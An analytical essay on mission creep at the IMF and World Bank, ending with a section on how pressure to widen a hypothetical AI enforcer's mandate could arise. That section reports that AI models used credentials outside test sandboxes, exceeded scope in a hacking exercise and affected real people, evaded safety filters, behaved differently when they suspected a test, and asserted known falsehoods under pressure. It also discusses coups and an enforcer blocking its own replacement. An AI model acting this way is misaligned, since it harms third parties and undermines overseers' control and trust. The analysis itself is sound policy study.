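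By April 2026 Bessent was more positive about the IMF and World Bank. Channels TV headlined its report *US Treasury Chief Backs IMF, World Bank After Criticism* (2026). In *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement*, he told ministers that the two institutions could help advance American economic goals "when focused on their core mandates".

On October 14, 2026, Bessent said the Fund was "making progress at getting back to basics" (Newsroom America, *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). He credited reviews that had shifted attention back to exchange rates and trade balances, poor countries' debts and financial risks. But he said the change "must go further", and that the Fund should cut less valuable work when it takes on new priorities. His example was the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which lends for long-term problems such as climate change. He warned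 that the Fund could be "sidelined" if it stayed quiet about global imbalances. He also promised to ask Congress to approve an increase in members' quotas.

If the Fund has narrowed its work, a member government drove the change. The United States announced what it wanted, and the Fund seems to have moved in that direction. The contrast with Shambaugh's complaint suggests that a powerful government's objection matters more when the government repeats it and puts money and membership at stake. But most of the evidence for a real change comes from Bessent, who has an interest in claiming success. Newsroom America's account mentions no decision to withdraw the climate or gender strategies, so the Fund's formal scope may have changed less than its priorities.

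The campaign has also asked the Fund to do more in some areas. In October 2025 Bessent wanted it to take a tougher stance on China's state-driven economic practices, according to Reuters' *Bessent urges IMF, World Bank to take tougher line on China* (2025). A year later he called for more analysis of how "non-market policies" contribute to global imbalances. The Fund has dealt with exchange rates and payments imbalances since 1944, but work on how governments support their own industries overlaps with industrial policy, one of the Fund's newest subjects.

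## Why the World Bank took on environment, governance and climate

Governments founded the World Bank alongside the IMF in 1944 to finance reconstruction after the Second World War and development in poorer countries. Under its founding treaty, loans should normally be for specific projects. The treaty doesn't mention the environment, corruption or climate change, but the Bank now works on all three.

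| Period | Main work added |
|---|---|
| 1940s and 1950s | Postwar reconstruction, then dams, power stations and roads |
| 1960s | Cheap loans to the poorest countries, and schools |
| 1970s | Farming, rural poverty and population |
| 1980s | Loans in return for changes in economic policy, and the environment |
| 1990s | Governance, corruption and rebuilding after wars |
| 2000s onward | Climate change |

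Robert McNamara, the World Bank's president from 1968 to 1981, increased its yearly lending more than tenfold. In *Martin Wolf Vs. the World Bank*, Wolf (2004) traces the Bank's failures to its commitment to lending almost regardless of conditions in the borrowing country, a flaw that McNamara made worse. McNamara sounds like Niskanen's budget-maximizing official, although governments also kept contributing money for the Bank to lend.

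The best-known complaint about this growth came from Jessica Einhorn, a managing director of the Bank until 1998. In *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (2001), she argued that the Bank faced demands no institution could meet and that it "strains credulity to portray the bank as a manageable organization" (quoted in an article on Global Policy Forum's site). An organization can become unmanageable because its owners keep adding tasks, not only because it expands its own mission, as "mission creep" suggests. Moisés Naím had made that case in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (1999), where he attributed the Bank's many goals partly to a lack of agreement about its basic mission, including among the governments that own it.

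### How campaigners reached the Bank through Congress

In the early 1980s the Bank helped Brazil build a highway through Rondônia, in the Amazon rain forest. Settlers followed the road, cleared vast areas of forest and brought diseases that killed indigenous people. American environmental groups publicized the damage, but they had no vote at the Bank and little influence in Brazil.

The campaigners did have influence in Congress. The Bank raises most of the money for its ordinary loans by selling bonds, but the International Development Association (IDA), its arm for the poorest countries, needs new contributions from governments every few years. Congress has to approve the American share, and it can threaten to withhold the money unless the Treasury presses for reform. Congress can't give orders to the Bank's staff, but the Treasury instructs the American executive director, according to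 GAO, Congress's audit office. The campaigners were therefore trying to influence the Bank from near the top of a long chain of delegation.

Congressional committees began hearings on the development banks' environmental record in 1983. Robert Kasten, a Republican senator whose subcommittee handled US contributions to the banks, took up the Rondônia case, and in 1985 the World Bank suspended payments for the project. In 1987 the Bank's president, Barber Conable, a former congressman, created an environment department.

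Congress went further in 1989 with the Pelosi amendment, named after Representative Nancy Pelosi. It forbids the American director to vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless an assessment of those effects has been available to the directors and the public for at least 120 days. Sanford and Fletcher (1998), in *Multilateral Development Banks' Environmental Assessment and Information Policies*, report that the United States opposed or abstained on many projects under this rule, and that the banks' boards "virtually always" approved them anyway. The United States held less than a fifth of the votes at the World Bank. Yet all the major development banks adopted assessment procedures, and most observers gave the amendment much of the credit.

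American votes rarely changed the result, so the pressure must have worked in other ways. Early publication gave campaigners time to organize, and managers who ignored American objections risked trouble over the next IDA contribution. By the mid-1990s the United States was opposing fewer loans, partly because its officials and the banks' staff settled problems informally before the vote.

### The Narmada dam and the Inspection Panel

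In 1985 the Bank agreed to lend $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada River. The reservoir would force at least 100,000 people to move. Indian protesters worked with groups in Washington, and in 1991 the Bank asked Bradford Morse, a former head of UNDP, to lead an independent review. In 1992 Morse reported that the Bank had not followed its own policies on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project. Management wanted to continue. That October the directors for the United States, Japan, Germany and several other countries tried to stop the loan, but the rest of the board outvoted them. India gave up the remaining money in March 1993.

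Representative Barney Frank, whose subcommittee had to authorize the next IDA contribution, demanded that the Bank publish more information and let an independent body hear complaints. Foreign Policy in Focus' *World Bank's Environmental Reform Agenda* calls the conditions set by Congress "crucial" in getting management to agree. In September 1993 the board created the Inspection Panel. People who believe the Bank has harmed them by breaking its own policies can ask the panel to investigate, but the board decides whether it does.

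In April 1993 management produced a plan to improve project quality, and GAO reports that the board rejected the first version. Like Congress, other governments evidently wanted better projects, though not necessarily more environmental work.

### Were the campaigners principals?

The campaigners had unusually good access to the American government. According to PEER, about 25 groups met officials every month to discuss the development banks' loans and policies, and the government's aid agency co-chaired the meetings. About 165 groups worldwide received the minutes.

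By Hawkins and colleagues' definition, the groups were still not principals, because they could neither grant the Bank authority nor take it away. For example, the administration argued that the Pelosi amendment didn't apply to the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the Bank's arm for lending to companies. Campaigners could object, but the rule was extended to the IFC only when Congress voted for it in a spending law for 1998.

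Member governments were therefore the main force behind the Bank's environmental work, even though people outside government proposed it. The work began largely as a restraint on the Bank, which had to hire environmental specialists and write assessments to obey rules against harmful projects. The Bank could then use those specialists to design environmental projects. Governments that try to limit the damage an organization does may end up expanding the range of work it does.

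### Did the reforms change what the Bank lent for?

The main statistical study of this episode, Nielson and Tierney's *Delegation to International Organizations* (2003), treats the Bank's member governments as a principal at the end of a long delegation chain. Nielson and Tierney argue that governments can rein in wayward staff through hiring, monitoring, procedural checks and new contracts. If so, protest alone shouldn't change lending, but lending should change once governments agree on a reform and alter the Bank's institutions.

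The researchers sorted the Bank's loans from 1980 to 2000 into five categories: traditional, agriculture, finance, social and environment. Traditional loans, mostly for large infrastructure, made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980. By 1998 social and environmental projects had become the most common types, according to *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims*, a BYU News release from Nielson's university. Environmental projects alone later reached 17 percent of the total. They found significant improvements after 1985 and 1992, when leaders in Congress threatened to withdraw funding.

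The timing supports their theory, but in the same years governments held the 1992 Earth Summit and private investors were financing more infrastructure in developing countries. Lyne, Nielson and Tierney later found that social lending grew while the great powers' views on it barely changed. Pressure over the environment can therefore explain only part of the move away from infrastructure.

In *World Bank Environmental Reform*, Gutner (2005) agreed that principal-agent theory was useful, but questioned whether the model was new and criticized the study's methods and data. Counting projects can mislead because projects differ in size. If 17 of every 100 projects are environmental and cost $50 million each, while the other 83 cost $200 million each, environmental projects receive less than 5 percent of the money. The results also depend on what counts as environmental. The World Bank's Independent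 Evaluation Group reports that environmental lending rose from a "small base in the 1990s" to nearly $3 billion in 2009 and 2010.

In *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*, Nielson and Tierney (2005) defended their contribution and proposed ways to answer Gutner's questions. Tierney then helped produce better data. In *Greenwashing or Mainstreaming?*, Powers, Roberts and Tierney (2009) used the budgets of individual projects from 1994 to 2007, which show how much of each project's money went to the environment. Budgets matter because a road project can include money for protecting a forest, while a loan with a green title may contain little environmental work.

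Researchers found that the World Bank came to talk much more about the environment but did not spend more on it in its ordinary projects, even after adopting its first environment strategy in 2001. Talk and spending did rise together in individual operations, however, so the language was not completely empty.

The Bank's own evaluators also reached mixed conclusions. The *OED Review of the Bank's Performance on the Environment* (World Bank, 2001) found that environmental performance had improved substantially since 1987. In 2008 the evaluators reviewed investments from nearly 7,000 projects begun since 1990 and concluded that the Bank and its sister institutions had often failed to carry out recent pledges, as Revkin (2008) reported in *The New York Times*.

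Together, the studies suggest that the reforms changed the Bank's procedures and the mix of projects it financed, but had much less effect on how staff designed an ordinary dam or road. The Bank's official language changed more than its spending did, at least after the mid-1990s.

### What happens when governments assign conflicting tasks

Gutner (2005), in *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, attributes this uneven record to "antinomic delegation", in which governments give an organization complex tasks that are difficult to build into its routines. The Bank's environmental mandate is difficult partly because it can conflict with lending. A manager who has to get loans approved quickly has little reason to welcome a study that might delay or stop one.

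The early history of environmental assessment fits this explanation. The banks required a full assessment only for projects in the highest-risk category. Sanford and Fletcher report that project managers tried, often successfully, to get their projects into the next category down, which required less analysis. Only about 10 to 20 percent of projects ended up in the highest-risk category. Specialists often worked separately from the people designing a project, and some assessments arrived too late to affect it.

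Borrowers and donors also wanted different things. In Environmental Defense Fund's *CSIS Study Critical Of World Bank, Other Development Banks*, a critic accused the Bank of making "contradictory promises" by offering borrowers faster and simpler loans while offering legislatures and campaigners more attention to the environment. Environmental Defense Fund had long campaigned against the Bank's projects. Gutner's theory suggests that making both promises need not be dishonest, since staff may make them because different principals want each one.

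Gutner also points out that the Bank is a principal as well as an agent. It lends to governments, which build the projects and may not keep their promises. At Narmada, Indian authorities were responsible for resettling people. Even if the Bank's staff had fully shared its directors' goals, they would still have had to control the borrower.

When an organization has conflicting tasks, its staff have to neglect something, which is a different problem from agency slack caused by ambitious staff. Governments can therefore always find evidence of disobedience, and they may respond by adding rules and specialists. These additions widen the organization's work without removing the conflict.

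### Staff and presidents who wanted the new missions

Some people inside the Bank had wanted environmental work before Congress took an interest. Robert Wade's history *Greening the Bank* (1997) goes back to 1970, when McNamara appointed an environmental adviser. But the adviser's office had only a handful of specialists in the early 1980s. Environmental work expanded greatly only after Congress pressed the Bank, so staff enthusiasm alone seems to have achieved little.

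The Bank's managers later found that the work helped them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the Bank, argues that from the mid-1990s the Bank appeased environmental groups by employing them as advisers and channeling loans through them. This gave some of the Bank's former opponents a reason to defend the work, like the beneficiaries in the ratchet effect.

Corruption is a better example of agent-driven expansion. The Bank's charter forbids it to interfere in its members' politics, and for decades its officials avoided the subject of corruption. Peter Eigen, one of the Bank's directors in Africa, wanted it to act, but he met resistance and left. In 1993 he founded the campaign group Transparency International.

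James Wolfensohn, who became the Bank's president in 1995, later recalled that its general counsel had warned him not to use the word "corruption". At the 1996 annual meetings he spoke of "the cancer of corruption" and argued that it was an economic problem because it took money from the poor and discouraged investment. This argument brought corruption within the Bank's mandate without a change to the charter, much as UNESCO's officials had treated bioethics as a question of human rights.

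Wolfensohn wanted the Bank to have a broader mission. Multinational Monitor's *Programmed to Fail*, a hostile account, describes a publicity campaign to present the Bank as devoted to ending poverty, with good governance and the environment among its other causes. Mark Malloch-Brown, who ran the campaign, later narrowed UNDP's mandate when he took over that agency, so he evidently didn't favor expansion everywhere.

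Wealthy governments had reasons to welcome the new work on governance. Clemens and Kremer argue that donors gain bargaining power by pooling their money in the Bank, and that its technical staff and multilateral status make its policy advice more acceptable to borrowers. The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, was also pressing other rich countries to outlaw foreign bribery at the time. Wolfensohn may have guessed that Washington would approve, in which case the expansion was anticipatory. But the charter's ban on political interference and the Bank's long silence suggest that governments would not have ordered the campaign.

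Losing customers could also encourage the Bank to look for new work. Devesh Kapur and Arvind Subramanian wrote in Project Syndicate's *Can the World Bank Redeem Itself?* that the Bank's leaders were "desperately seeking a new mission" as private capital and Chinese money reduced the need for its loans.

### How governments added a climate mission and then removed its target

The Bank already had a climate plan when governments asked it to do much more. In October 2022 US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen called on management to draw up a reform plan to help the Bank deal with global problems such as climate change, and other wealthy governments supported the idea. The Bank's president, David Malpass, had recently avoided saying whether he accepted that burning fossil fuels was warming the planet. He left before his term ended, and President Biden nominated Ajay Banga, who took over in June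 2023.

That year the Bank added "a livable planet" to its mission statement and set a goal of putting 45 percent of its yearly lending into projects with climate benefits. Banga's version of the mission had five categories and 18 subcategories, according to CSIS's *The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund Should Do Less*. Governments clearly drove this expansion. They asked for it openly and then chose a president to carry it out, although management worked out many of the details.

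The target lasted less than three years. Bessent demanded its removal as part of his campaign to return the Bank and the IMF to their core missions. In October 2025, executive directors for France and 18 other shareholders signed a letter supporting the Bank's climate work (Lawder, *World Bank to abandon goal to devote 45% of lending resources*, 2026). The directors for the United States, Russia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia did not sign, and India and Japan abstained. A bloc of nearly 100 countries also wanted to keep the climate finance commitments (World Resources Institute, *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan*, 2026). The Bank still announced on June 29, 2026, that it would drop the target.

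The climate plan was about to expire, which probably helped the smaller group, because the plan's supporters needed a decision to keep it in force. The Bank extended the plan without the 45 percent target or an older 35 percent target. The United States also had bargaining power beyond its votes, since it is the largest shareholder and IDA depends on contributions.

It is less clear how much lending will change. Banga (2026), in *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga*, put the previous year's climate benefits at $96 billion, half of it from private capital. Total financing exceeded $230 billion, of which $112 billion was private, so climate made up roughly 40 percent of the Bank Group's own financing, not far below the abandoned target. But that financial year ended the day after the announcement, so the figures cover a period when the target still applied.

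The Bank's climate finance target may also have changed how staff described projects. Breakthrough Institute's *It's Time for the World Bank to Scrap Its Climate Finance Targets* argues that the target encouraged staff to satisfy accounting rules instead of reducing poverty. Banga now promotes "smart development", which puts jobs first but still includes drought-resistant farming and storm-resistant infrastructure. If staff once emphasized an irrigation project's climate benefits and now emphasize its jobs, the Bank's priorities could appear to change a great deal without any change to the project.

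### Nuclear power, gas and the reorganization

The United States has also asked the Bank to take on new work. In June 2025 the board agreed to let the Bank finance nuclear power again, after decades of staying out of the field. Bessent has since announced an American contribution to a Nuclear Energy Assistance Trust Fund, Newsroom America reports. The US government is thus earmarking money for a new task while accusing the Bank of "years of mission creep".

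The Bank stopped financing most oil and gas extraction after 2019, and the board did not agree to reverse that policy when it accepted nuclear power. In October 2026 Bessent was still asking the Bank to "formally retire" the ban, although he welcomed an IDA project on gas supply in West Africa. He also supported a minerals plan that includes deep-sea mining. He seems to want to change what the Bank does more than to shrink it.

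Banga has meanwhile reorganized the Bank around jobs and private investment. He says it has cut the average time to prepare a project from 19 months to nine and replaced 153 performance measures with 22. Faster preparation helps borrowers, but it could revive the old conflict if specialists have less time to assess environmental damage.

The Center for Global Development (2026) welcomed the early reforms but criticized the changes that followed. The Bank was centralizing its experts, merging teams with the IFC and preparing to stop hiring short-term consultants, who made up a quarter of its workforce. Only 40 percent of staff in an internal survey thought the Bank had a culture of openness and trust. Shareholder governments were partly responsible for the changes because they had pressed for limits on budgets and staffing despite record profits.

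Governments don't seem to have dictated the form of the Bank's reorganization, however. The United States gave the IMF a similar warning about mission creep, and the IMF did not reorganize itself in this way. Kenny (2026), in *The World Bank is Ripping Itself Apart*, found in October that the upheaval was continuing with remarkably little explanation. Without a fuller explanation, outsiders can't easily tell which changes governments requested and which managers chose while governments were demanding reform.

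## Where pressure to widen an AI enforcer's mandate would come from

The idea of an AI enforcer comes from writers who wanted a way to stop arms races and similar disasters that states can't prevent on their own. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency could stop any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world government could be a singleton, and so could a machine far more capable than any person. Bostrom suggests that people might hardly notice such a machine, because it could act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security, and leave everything else alone.

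Bostrom also thinks it would be a mistake to assume that a singleton must behave like a large bureaucracy and tend to expand its own powers. Some singletons might and others might not. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that the machine would expand by itself, but it leaves out the people in charge of it. Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals, and they could decide to give it more to do.

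Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that once AI can do the work people do, it will be technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and successors read the founding texts differently. Engineers can copy software exactly and repair damaged copies, so an institution made of software could keep checking itself against the original.

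That kind of stability would protect a narrow mandate, but it would protect later additions just as well. Pressure to add to the mandate could come from the system's own goals, its overseers' requests, or training that leads it to guess what its overseers would like.

### The system's own goals

An AI system might expand its work because training gave it a goal that its developers didn't intend, or because it pursued the intended goal too eagerly. An enforcer whose only task was to prevent the building of one kind of weapon could do that better if it read everyone's mail, so it would have a reason to do so even if it had no interest in power for its own sake. The International Court of Justice's argument for implied powers was a milder form of this reasoning.

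Current evidence mostly concerns this second kind of overreach. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published test results for Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. A developer can evidently reduce such behavior a great deal between versions, but Mythos 5 was also a leading model despite its much higher rate.

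Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

The problem is much rarer in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its own use of another model, Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and a few attempts to access a service illegitimately. These made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and they served the user's task rather than a separate goal of the model's. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

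A rate of 0.01 percent could still matter for an enforcer, because a system that made a million decisions a day might overstep up to 100 times a day. Nobody knows whether rates from a company's everyday work would carry over to enforcement, where people would try to evade the system and it might have many more chances to exceed its authority.

Better training would reduce this source of pressure, as would denying the system access to anything it doesn't need. Shortening the list of rules wouldn't help much, because a system that oversteps to finish its task is already ignoring its limits.

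Tests may also make a system look safer than it is. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an audit of Mythos 5.2, a reviewer found internal signs that the model suspected a test and that this suspicion had influenced a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Researchers have the same difficulty telling loyal organizations from cautious ones. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behavior is low.

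### Requests from the overseers

If developers solved this problem completely, the enforcer would do exactly what its overseers told it to. It would never expand its mandate on its own, but it would accept every expansion they ordered.

Governments would also find it easy to give an AI enforcer new tasks. Even an existing organization needs money for staff when governments give it new work, but an enforcer that could already find a forbidden weapon anywhere in the world might need only a new instruction to look for tax evasion or banned books. Bostrom's singleton has to be strong enough to defeat any challenger, so if it performed only a few minimal tasks, most of its abilities would be idle most of the time, and its overseers would presumably notice.

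Developers can already change what a model will do without building a new one. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can get Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic also changes the safeguards between versions. Pogorelec reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than the previous version. Anthropic maintains that the new safeguards are just as robust, so they may just be more accurate. But the company adjusted them without anything like the votes and treaty negotiations that slow changes to an international organization's charter.

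Perfect obedience would also remove a restraint that human institutions have. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. Their refusal would matter less if AI systems could do their work. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one leader, if someone has secretly built in such a loyalty, or if only a small group has access to the most capable systems. The argument is a forecast, and it depends on AI replacing most of the people whose help a coup requires. If it is right, making an enforcer more obedient would reduce the risk from its own errors but increase the risk that a few overseers could use it to seize power.

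A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense shows how strongly an overseer may resist limits on its use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

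Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, but Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

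The government's refusal doesn't prove that it planned to use Claude in either way. A buyer may want to leave future uses unrestricted, and a military has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change a system it relies on. But an enforcer's limits would bind its overseers only if someone else could keep those limits in place, and here the government treated a supplier's influence as the threat. Overseers of an AI enforcer who took the same view would probably want to remove outside restraints early, perhaps before they had any new task in mind.

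Dividing authority would help more than further work on the system. If several governments had to approve each new rule, any one of them could block an expansion, though it could also block the reversal of an earlier one.

### A system that guesses what its overseers want

The enforcer might also expand its role without being ordered to or wanting to. Suppose it may act only against people building a forbidden weapon, and its overseers regularly review its decisions in doubtful cases. They approve of 70 percent of its decisions to step in and 50 percent of its decisions to hold back. If the developers train the system to earn more approval, it will step in more often. After several rounds of training, it may be stopping research that only resembles weapons work, even though nobody has changed the rule.

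This is the AI equivalent of anticipatory expansion in human institutions, and it would be just as hard to detect, because auditors looking for disobedience would find none.

There is only indirect evidence that today's models would widen their own tasks to please the people in charge. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. But following an explicit request is different from guessing an unspoken one. The audit of Mythos 5.2 is somewhat more relevant, because it suggests that a model can work out that someone is testing it and choose differently as a result.

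One remedy would be to make the enforcer wait for explicit instructions and do nothing in doubtful cases. This would leave some real violations unpunished, and overseers who wanted more could still ask for it. People with no stake in the outcome could also review its decisions. If developers stopped retraining the system, it would not learn new habits of this kind, but it would keep existing ones. They could also check it against a stored original, an idea based on Finnveden and colleagues' argument, but this would not correct the problem if the original was already too eager to please.

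| Design of the enforcer | Pressure from its own goals | Pressure from overseers' requests | Pressure from guessing their wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every valid instruction | Removed | Remains | Removed only if it waits for explicit instructions |
| Refuses every amendment | Remains, and nobody can correct it | Blocked, unless overseers can replace the system | Remains if it can reinterpret its rules |
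| Accepts changes that several independent bodies approve | Remains | Blocked while one of them objects | Reduced if they all review its decisions |

### What it would cost to refuse every amendment

An enforcer that refused all changes to its rules would be an extreme version of the trustees that governments find hard to rein in. No later government could order it to start policing tax evasion, but nobody could correct a mistake in the original rules either. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about how long such a system could last, the mistake might outlast every government on Earth. Bostrom points out that a badly run state may face competition from better-run neighbors or lose its people to them. A bad singleton would face neither pressure, because it would have no neighbors.

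Suppose the founders see a 20 percent chance that their rules contain a serious mistake, and a 30 percent chance that later overseers would misuse a power to amend them. If both would do equal damage, and overseers would always fix a mistake when they could, it is safer to forbid amendments. But both chances should rise with time, the first because conditions will change after the rules are written, and the second because more governments will have an opportunity to misuse the power. Over a long enough period both dangers become likely, and the founders have to ask which kind of damage someone could still undo. Overseers who widened the mandate might narrow it again later, unless they had used the wider powers to prevent anyone from narrowing it.

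Even if the text of an AI enforcer's mandate could not be changed, its meaning would still be open to interpretation. A rule against nuclear weapons doesn't settle what the enforcer should do about a new weapon that is just as destructive but works differently. The enforcer may fail at its purpose if it reads the rule strictly, but reading the rule broadly would widen its mandate without an amendment, as happened with the UN.

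Overseers could also get around the enforcer's refusal by switching it off. Or they could leave it running and build a second system with wider powers, much as OECD members got around their unanimity rule by founding the International Energy Agency. To prevent this, the enforcer would need authority to stop people from replacing it or building a rival. That is a very large power to give a system meant to do little, and it is close to the first power in Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

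A compromise would let overseers remove rules easily but add them only by wide agreement, the reverse of the usual position at the UN. But it would be hard to decide which changes count as removals. If a ban on a class of weapons exempts medical research, for example, repealing the exemption shortens the text but gives the enforcer more to do. Whoever had to rule on such cases would hold much of the power that the design was meant to limit.

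### Where the comparison with human institutions is weakest

Nobody has put an AI in charge of enforcing rules against states. Today's models write code and answer questions for paying customers. The Pentagon case is a dispute between a government and a supplier about terms of use, so it only loosely resembles a vote to widen a mandate. Future systems may also differ from Mythos 5.2 at least as much as Mythos 5.2 differs from Mythos 5.

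The histories of the IMF and the World Bank are a poor guide to what an AI enforcer would do on its own, because its motives would depend on its training and it might have nothing like a career or professional loyalty. These histories are more useful for predicting how its overseers would behave, since they would probably be governments or companies that answer to governments. But a single company or government might build and control an AI enforcer alone, and it would not need to persuade other members to widen the mandate.
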